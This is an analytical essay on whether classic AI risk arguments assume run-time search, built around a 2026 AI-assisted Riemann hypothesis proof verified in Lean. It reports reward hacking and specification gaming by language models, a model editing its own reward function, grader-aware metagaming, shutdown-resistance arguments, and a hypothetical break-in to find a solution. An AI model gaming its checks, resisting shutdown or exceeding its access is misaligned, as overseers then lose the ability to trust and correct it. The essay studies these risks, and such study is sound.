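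Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the scenario widely known. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts how Bostrom's machine turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Its task, unlike the paperclip maximizer's, can be finished. But the machine can't tell in advance how hard the problem is, and like the machine with 32 paperclips, it could go on checking its answer forever.

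The argument needs several assumptions:

- The machine has one final goal, so nothing else it values can outweigh an answer.
- Its plans lose nothing for the means they use, so even a tiny gain in its chance of success is reason enough to take the solar system.
- Its candidates are actions anywhere in the physical world, not only lines of mathematics.
- It is powerful enough to carry the plan out. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, lists this as a separate premise, that the machine has the means to bring any resource on Earth under its control.

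### Claude and Alpöge

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by treating each whole number x as if it had a 1/ln x chance of being prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes below a million, about 130 more than the true count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't exceed about 550, and it can grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

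In August 2026 Anthropic asked its language model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't, but the attempt produced a lesser result. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

In October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers, one of which proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis is that all the important points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians already knew that these points lie less than 1/2 from the line, and the new paper proved that they lie at most 3/8 from it.

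Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that he was pursuing a combination of two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right analogous situation. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

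The argument is based on Sergei Stepanov's method for proving an analogue of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. The method shows that an equation has few solutions by constructing a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, repeated m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most D/m solutions. For example, if D is 10,500 and m is 100, the equation has at most 105 solutions.

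Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge compares finding one to differentiating a whole number. The simplified setting suggested a substitute, a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates some of the missing repetition. Claude proposed a chain of √X links for primes up to X, or a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

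According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, the result seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI proofs. But the details of who did what come mainly from Alpöge, and his outline doesn't make sense to specialists. One told the magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

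The model was an unreleased version of Claude. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing power the work took, and regards that amount as central to understanding how the proof was possible. A finished proof also leaves out failed ideas, so the code can't show how much searching Claude did.

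### Lean as the goal test

Alpöge released about 17.4 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Claude and Alpöge generated proofs and Lean tested them, the same generate-and-test arrangement that the Logic Theorist used in 1956.

The day after the announcement, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, endorsed the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how the checking worked:

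1. Separately written tools compared the conclusion with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. This rules out a valid proof of some other theorem.
2. An independent rebuild from the code reproduced the exported proof byte for byte.
3. Several checking programs, including Lean's own, accepted every step.
4. The records showed that the main results use only Lean's standard axioms. An extra axiom could have smuggled in the conclusion.

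People had written the formal statement before the proof existed, as part of a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes. The goal was therefore separate from the system pursuing it, and Claude couldn't pass the test by quietly choosing an easier goal.

Even with an exact test, a search still needs a good generator. If each of the 17.4 million lines offered only two choices, there would be about 10^5,200,000 possible texts. The solar system contains roughly 10^57 atoms. If every atom had checked a trillion texts per second since the beginning of the universe, they would have checked fewer than 10^87 in total. Even computronium is useless for a blind search of this size, so nearly all of the reduction in the search had to come from knowledge, as Newell and Simon would have expected. More computing may help a search that knowledge already guides,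 but the Riemann proof doesn't show how much.

Lean isn't a perfect test either. Aaronson notes that past bugs in its core allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to "prove" something false. He saw no sign of that here, and such an exploit would have had to work against several checkers at once.

The test also doesn't measure understanding, which mathematicians want from a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs have failed on both counts. This is mainly a dispute about the word "proof", since the theorem is true whether or not anyone understands why. But the result mildly resembles the stories about wishes, because Lean doesn't check for brevity or clarity and the proof runs to about 250,000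 pages. Alpöge expects it to become much shorter. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already unpacked OpenAI's earlier result.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has a slower test. It requires publication and general acceptance by mathematicians after at least two years. Its president told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize for a proof found with AI, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

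### The assumptions that were missing

| | Imagined machine | Claude and Alpöge with Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Compares candidates at run time | Yes, plans of action | Very probably, lines of argument |
| Separate goal or test | Yes, an answer to one question | Yes, Mathlib's statement and the checkers |
| Predictive model | Of the physical world | Exact for steps in Lean, learned for everything else |
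| Range of candidates | Anything matter can do | Mathematics and code, within the access Claude had |
| New goal without retraining | The machine would resist | Yes, with a new prompt and formal statement |
| Cost of means | None | Limits set by people, and whatever training taught Claude to avoid |

The August attempt is the best evidence that Claude did not have the proof as its only goal. When the attempt failed, Claude wrote up a by-product and asked for a human check, whereas a machine with no other goal would have tried to get more computers.

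Computing power is useful for such a problem, as the scenario assumed. But Claude worked for a company that already had an enormous amount of it, so the proof didn't test what Claude would do if it needed more and its developers refused.

The range of candidates was narrow mainly because of the task. A language model that works on a computer can consider actions other than mathematics. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, imagines Claude breaking into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution. Snider expects that security procedures, tightened after an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, would have intervened. If so, part of the safety came from controls outside the model.

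### A warning sign or good news

Yudkowsky regards the proof as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". This problem was chosen beforehand, whereas sceptics could say of earlier results that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. He expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He compares the news to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons need about 90 per cent, so the uranium isn't an immediate danger, but the same process might soon produce weapons-grade material.

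Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who maintains the verification records, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". Häggström (2026) quotes this remark in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* and agrees with Yudkowsky, arguing that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was for a solution in 2035. One response was that the problem must have been easier than people thought. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, replied that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier than people think.

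Williams mentions that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This would be little comfort if AI research is one of those subjects. Parts of it are easy to test, such as how fast a program runs or how well a network predicts text, though many of these tests need an expensive experiment and none is as exact as checking a proof in Lean. There is no comparable test for whether a much more capable system would still behave well. If AI improves fastest where tests are good, its capabilities could improve faster than its safety.

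Snider accepts that the proof means faster progress but disputes that it makes disaster more likely. Snider considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act broadly in the world. Snider also sees no sign of the "sharp left turn" that some writers had predicted, in which a system's abilities generalise much further than its good behaviour. Claude could have called the problem too hard or steered Alpöge towards an easier one, and Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed, but Claude kept working. A model that can get through 175,000 files of Lean might also be able to analyse the billions of features inside a neural network, and so help make later systems safe.

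This is a reasonable case for trying to automate safety research, but it offers little evidence of good behaviour. Snider relies partly on the fact that no misconduct made the news. One commenter also asked how research differs from acting broadly in the world. The distinction is less clear than Snider needs it to be, since he says people can leave Claude unsupervised on a computer for weeks.

Another commenter, Random Developer, replied that the good news depends on how hard alignment is. A machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis may also solve alignment if the two problems are about equally hard. But if alignment is much harder, or impossible in any lasting form, the machine will speed up AI development long before it helps with safety. Random Developer suspects that current methods will fail once a superintelligence has a strong reason to get around them.

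One harmless success is weak evidence against that suspicion, because both sides expected it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that future versions of Claude will stay safe or that they will become dangerous at some later stage. If this proof had a 99 per cent chance of doing no harm under the first view and a 95 per cent chance under the second, the outcome raises the probability of the first view from 50 per cent to about 51.

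### Testing a conditional claim

The scenario is a conditional claim that a machine will take whatever resources raise its chance of success if its only goal is to find an answer, regardless of the consequences, and it has enough power and can act anywhere. As far as anyone can tell, Claude didn't meet these conditions, so its good behaviour doesn't refute the claim. The proof doesn't confirm it either, since the disaster was supposed to follow from the machine's goal and freedom of action, not from its skill at number theory.

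The event does count against the belief that any machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would be too dangerous to have around. This belief often accompanied the scenario, and Sutherland's remark came close to expressing it. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all such machines, but it doesn't show how often training will produce dangerous ones, and a machine with a hidden goal might have produced the same proof.

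## Which risk arguments depend on search

The machine in the Riemann scenario compares plans by their outcomes and picks the one that makes a proof most likely. It is unclear how many trained networks work that way, so some older arguments about AI risk may not apply to those networks. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that most earlier writing on the subject relied on abstract concepts, particularly from classical AI, and did not connect them to modern machine learning.

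Four claims seem to assume search:

- Almost any goal leads to the same dangerous subgoals.
- A machine will meet a literal goal in harmful ways that nobody intended.
- A general search procedure, which could pursue any goal, would make a system's abilities jump.
- A machine is safe if it shows its plans to people instead of carrying them out.

One way to test each claim is to ask whether it still holds for a system that never compares outcomes at run time and relies only on behaviors learned in training.

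### Habits and steering

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the common description of a network trained by reinforcement learning as trying to get reward. Turner describes reward as a signal that training uses to change the network, making certain actions more likely in certain situations. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the robot learns routines for spotting rubbish and picking it up, but there is no particular reason for it to start pursuing button presses. Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust a network's choices directly from reward. This excludes AlphaZero, which explicitly searches for moves with high values.

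In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does and leave its mechanism open. They compare it to an engine, which may be a rocket or a hamster wheel as long as it produces motion. They divide the work into prediction and steering, which means bringing about a particular kind of outcome (*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*). Good predictors tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict, but two equally good steerers may aim for different outcomes.

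Their example of steering is the chess program Stockfish, which searches, but a network that wins at chess without searching also steers by their definition. The definition makes their argument more general, but we can't tell from it whether a system will find a route that nobody has shown it, and several of the arguments below depend on that.

### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

The argument for instrumental subgoals, which the chess robot and the paperclip maximizer illustrate, has three premises:

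1. A system has a goal that concerns the state of the world.
2. For almost any such goal, staying in operation and gaining resources make success more likely.
3. The system predicts the outcomes of different plans and carries out the one that serves its goal best. (search)

It follows that the system will try to stay in operation and gain resources, unless its goal counts against doing so.

The second premise has mathematical support. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Turner and others, who measure how powerful a state is by averaging its value over many different reward functions. In many environments, the best policies for randomly chosen rewards tend to move towards states with high power. Suppose a system can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and reach any one of three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest,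 staying on is better for three goals in four. If the system could reach 99 states by staying on, that share would rise to 99 in 100.

The theorem concerns which choices are best, so a lookup table containing the best choices would show the same tendency. But something has to find those choices, and if the system doesn't do so at run time, training must have done it beforehand. This suggests a version of the argument without search:

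1. Training rewards good results on many tasks.
2. On many of those tasks, gaining resources improves the results.
3. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely in similar situations.

The system then acquires a habit of gaining resources, which may persist where nobody wants it. Ngo and colleagues describe this possibility, and in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe another way it could arise. They note that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. A shop might reward an ordering program for keeping the warehouse full, since full shelves usually lead to sales. The program could then keep filling the warehouse after customers had stopped buying.

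The habit-based version of the argument supports resource-seeking better than self-preservation. Many training tasks require money, memory or information, but few give a system the chance to prevent its own shutdown, and training can't reward an action that never occurs. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a household robot made of a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". The robot could reliably tidy a house. But it doesn't search for better ways to get a tidy house, so there is no reason to expect it to find strange new ones or make itself more single-minded.

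Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that training on difficult tasks rewards something more general than rules about hallways. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they argue that curing a disease such as cancer probably requires a system that persists when it meets obstacles, and that persistence is useful even if its target is slightly wrong. For example, prehistoric people who persistently pursued hot meals had more descendants, even though that wasn't their goal. A system with a general habit of getting around obstacles might treat an off switch as another obstacle. This is the best version of the argument from habit, but a system that meets an unfamiliar obstacle has to work out how to get around it, which usually means considering more than one possibility.

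Turner's essay also relies on prediction. Turner argues that an intelligent robot that cares about putting rubbish away wouldn't press its own reward button, because it would predict that doing so would change what it cares about and that less rubbish would then reach the bin. A footnote credits Quintin Pope with the remark that such a robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop other people from changing its values. Both points assume that the robot compares futures. The claim about instrumental subgoals is therefore stronger for systems that search. Habit can explain a tendency to accumulate resources, but it gives much less reason to expect a system to resist a shutdown it has never experienced.

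### Goals that leave something out

The second claim is the moral of the stories about wishes:

1. A system's goal leaves out something that people care about.
2. Some ways of scoring well on the goal sacrifice what it leaves out.
3. The system compares many options and picks the one with the highest score. (search)

One risk argument is that a system that searches for high-scoring actions will tend to pick a harmful one when its reward leaves out something important. The same result can occur without search at run time, because actions can be compared during training instead. The system tries many actions during training, and some score well by sacrificing what the reward leaves out. Training makes those actions more likely, and the finished system repeats them without considering alternatives.

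Ngo and colleagues describe a case in which researchers wanted a simulated claw to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts through a camera. The claw learned to move between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. The trained network could have learned this without comparing grasping with pretending to grasp, because it only needed to have moved that way at some point and received approval for it.

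Grace objects to both versions because in them someone writes down a goal and forgets part of it, whereas modern systems learn from examples. A network that has learned from photographs of faces almost never leaves out the nose, though a child drawing a face from memory might. Grace suspects that a network trained on human values would similarly get them only slightly wrong, and that such a small error might do little harm.

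This is a good objection to the idea that a learned goal would omit something as obvious as whether the mother is alive. It is less convincing about small errors. A program that generates faces produces typical ones, not the strangest image that still counts as a face. Reinforcement learning, however, does push towards high scores. Ngo and colleagues note that language models trained on a learned measure of human approval frequently produce text that scores very highly on the measure but that people rate badly. How strong the pressure towards a high score is matters, and training can apply that pressure just as a search at run time can.

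### Reward shortcuts in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have found many cases of language models taking such shortcuts, which they call specification gaming or reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models from several companies on eight kinds of task in which an unintended action would score well. For example, a model could make up an answer when it lacked the information it needed. Every leading model tested took such actions in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often.

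They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of shortcuts by 32 to 170 per cent. On average, the rate rose by 301 per cent in coding tasks and 43 per cent in the others. Much of the training had used coding problems, so this difference suggests that the habit of taking shortcuts is strongest in the kinds of task used in training. But part of the rise may come from greater skill, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to take a shortcut.

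Varying how long the models reason compares habit and deliberation more directly. More reasoning should reduce shortcuts if they are instinctive and the models' reasoning is mostly well-behaved, but increase them if the models work them out on purpose. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this way took more shortcuts with high reasoning effort than with low. However, the margins of error overlapped for three of the six, and every model had at least one setting where the effect went the other way. With no written reasoning, the two Claude models took shortcuts at least as often as they did at any other reasoning level. Some shortcuts evidently don't need written deliberation, although a single pass through the network might still contain a brief comparison of options.

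*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models took shortcuts in simple simulated environments without any training on those tasks. The models therefore can't have learned the habit from those tasks, but they could still have a broader habit of going for the visible score. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models that had learned shortcuts in coding also misbehaved more widely. It found no wider misbehaviour on its main test and only suggestive evidence of it in further tests of deceptiveness.

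Models also seem to reason more about how their tasks are graded or overseen as training goes on. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports this trend in OpenAI's o3 and newer models, even in games. In a follow-up to the 2022 essay, Turner warns against concluding from such reasoning that models choose actions by predicting the grader's response. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may only mean "doing well", may be imitating what people have written about AI, or may want reward as a means to something else.

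Turner distinguishes shortcuts from the pursuit of reward for its own sake, and regards nearly everything researchers have observed as shortcuts. In an Anthropic experiment Turner cites, a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, despite training meant to lead it toward doing so. But Turner retracts one argument from 2022, that a network could not learn to seek reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

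*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish a model that aims to please its grader from one that aims to do the task. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore train a model on documents that make it believe the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, then observe whether it follows the grader or the user. If it follows the grader, a fixed habit of taking one particular shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Even then, the model may not be comparing outcomes, since "do what the grader likes" could itself be a habit.

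Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of harm. Two studies supported it, but they found low rates of the most serious behaviour and did not confirm reward hacking under natural conditions. The review leaves open whether models that appear to deceive strategically are pursuing a goal or matching patterns in artificial prompts.

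The evidence shows that trained systems take shortcuts, but it fits learned habits at least as well as it fits a comparison of outcomes. Scattered errors of the kind Hägele and colleagues measured don't show which is responsible either, because a habit can be as inconsistent as a search. The claim about literal goals does not depend on search at run time, since a model that makes up an answer from habit misleads its user as much as one that weighed the alternatives. Search matters for the more spectacular outcomes, such as exploding the gas main, because training is unlikely to have rewarded them and so made them habits.

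### A search that can pursue any goal

The argument for a sudden jump in ability goes like this:

1. A general search procedure can find plans for any goal, using whatever its model of the world contains. (search)
2. A network may learn a great deal about the world before it has such a procedure.
3. Training may then complete the procedure quickly.

A network that learned general-purpose search could use everything it knew to pursue any goal. *Agents are dangerous*, a page from a wiki on the theory of agents, states this premise when it describes general-purpose search as limited only by the system's world model. Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument gives a reason to expect training to find such a procedure, because one general method takes less space than many separate answers.

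The jump is hard to reproduce in a system that has only habits. In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why by comparing a driver who has memorised the turns for one journey with a driver who has learned the street map and can plan a route between any two points on it. They also recount an experiment by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre with a wasp that drags a cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and it did so forty times. A system made of such routines improves one routine at a time, so it should get better at some tasks without getting better at others.

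The wasp also shows how blurred the distinction can be. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say whether it had learned from experience or just had a slightly better rule. They argue that even small amounts of imagination and planning are useful, which is why a mouse's brain is worth the extra energy it uses compared with a spider's. If so, training should reward partial search as well, and general ability could develop gradually. That weakens the third premise, although they think the result would be extremely dangerous even if it developed gradually.

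Being able to take on any goal does not by itself require search. A language model can take on a new goal whenever a user types one, apparently because it has learned to follow instructions in general. Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that was trained to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French. But a model that accepts an instruction may still be unable to find a way to carry it out when no familiar method works.

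People can also add search from outside the network, by writing a program that uses a model to generate many plans and then tests them. Ability might then jump without any change to the network, though the size of the jump would depend on the quality of the plans and tests. The third claim therefore requires search, either inside the network or around it, to become effective suddenly, because gradual improvement in search would make systems more capable without producing the jump.

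### Showing a plan instead of carrying it out

The fourth claim is a proposal to avoid the danger by building AI as a tool rather than an agent. Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought the institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each one and displays the best, and the user is free to ignore it.

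Both kinds of program begin by calculating which action would score highest, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user. The argument is:

1. An intelligent system works by scoring possible actions, and its programmers can separate the scoring from the acting. (search)
2. A program that only displays the result has no motive to mislead anyone.
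3. People can reject a bad plan before it does any harm.

Karnofsky concluded that a very intelligent tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. Search makes this argument reassuring because the program has an explicit list of options with a score for each, so a person can look at the alternatives and ask why one scored highest.

Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps can't check every route and would use something like A*. He added that for harder problems, the plan a system finds also depends on which plans are easy for it to find. A person may be unable to check the result. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If the designers tell the system to choose explanations that people understand, it has to predict how each explanation will affect the reader. It might then choose one that is false but has good effects,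 or a prediction that comes true only because somebody read it.

Yudkowsky also doubted that tools were the natural form of software. A car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places orders without a person approving each action. He did not rule out building a planning tool, but he thought it would need much the same safety expertise as building an agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a system built only to predict must steer, because good predictions may require it to design and carry out experiments. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the magazine Reason, objects that a weather model unable to run experiments is just less accurate. Karnofsky had similarly argued in 2012 that a tool that needs more data can tell its user what to collect and let the user decide whether to collect it. This is a sound answer if people are willing to accept slower or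 less accurate results.

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) tries to show that a system can be dangerous even if it has no goals and does not plan. In the story, a user asks a language model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by the next day. The model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for something better, it writes a short program that would prompt the model for ideas, have it write code for each idea, and run the code. If the user ran this program, it could grow into a large system that improves itself and pursues paperclips. The model produces an agent because an agent happens to be an effective answer to the question, even though the model has no goal of creating one.

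Veedrac acknowledges that the post draws on Yudkowsky's story about the Outcome Pump, but says that search enters the post's own story only during training and as a result of the model's answer. A commenter on the Alignment Forum complained that the post presents an intuition as an argument. The complaint is partly fair, because the story assumes that a model trained on ordinary text would produce an answer far better than anything in that text. In what Veedrac calls the true ending, the user reads the program and decides not to run it, so Karnofsky's safeguard works. The safeguard would be less reliable if the plan were too complicated to judge, or if many users were in a hurry.

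Ngo and colleagues give a simpler version that doesn't involve search. If people reward answers that convince them, and some of their beliefs are false, training may reinforce being convincing over being right. The system could then learn to present a bad plan persuasively, with no motive for doing so and no list of scored alternatives for a user to inspect. Karnofsky's second premise fails for such a system even though the system only displays text.

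Karnofsky's claim is stronger when a system uses search, provided that people can read the search and its scores. Showing people a plan gives them a chance to stop it, however it was produced. But if they can't see the alternatives, they have to judge the plan on its own, and training may have made it look better than it is.
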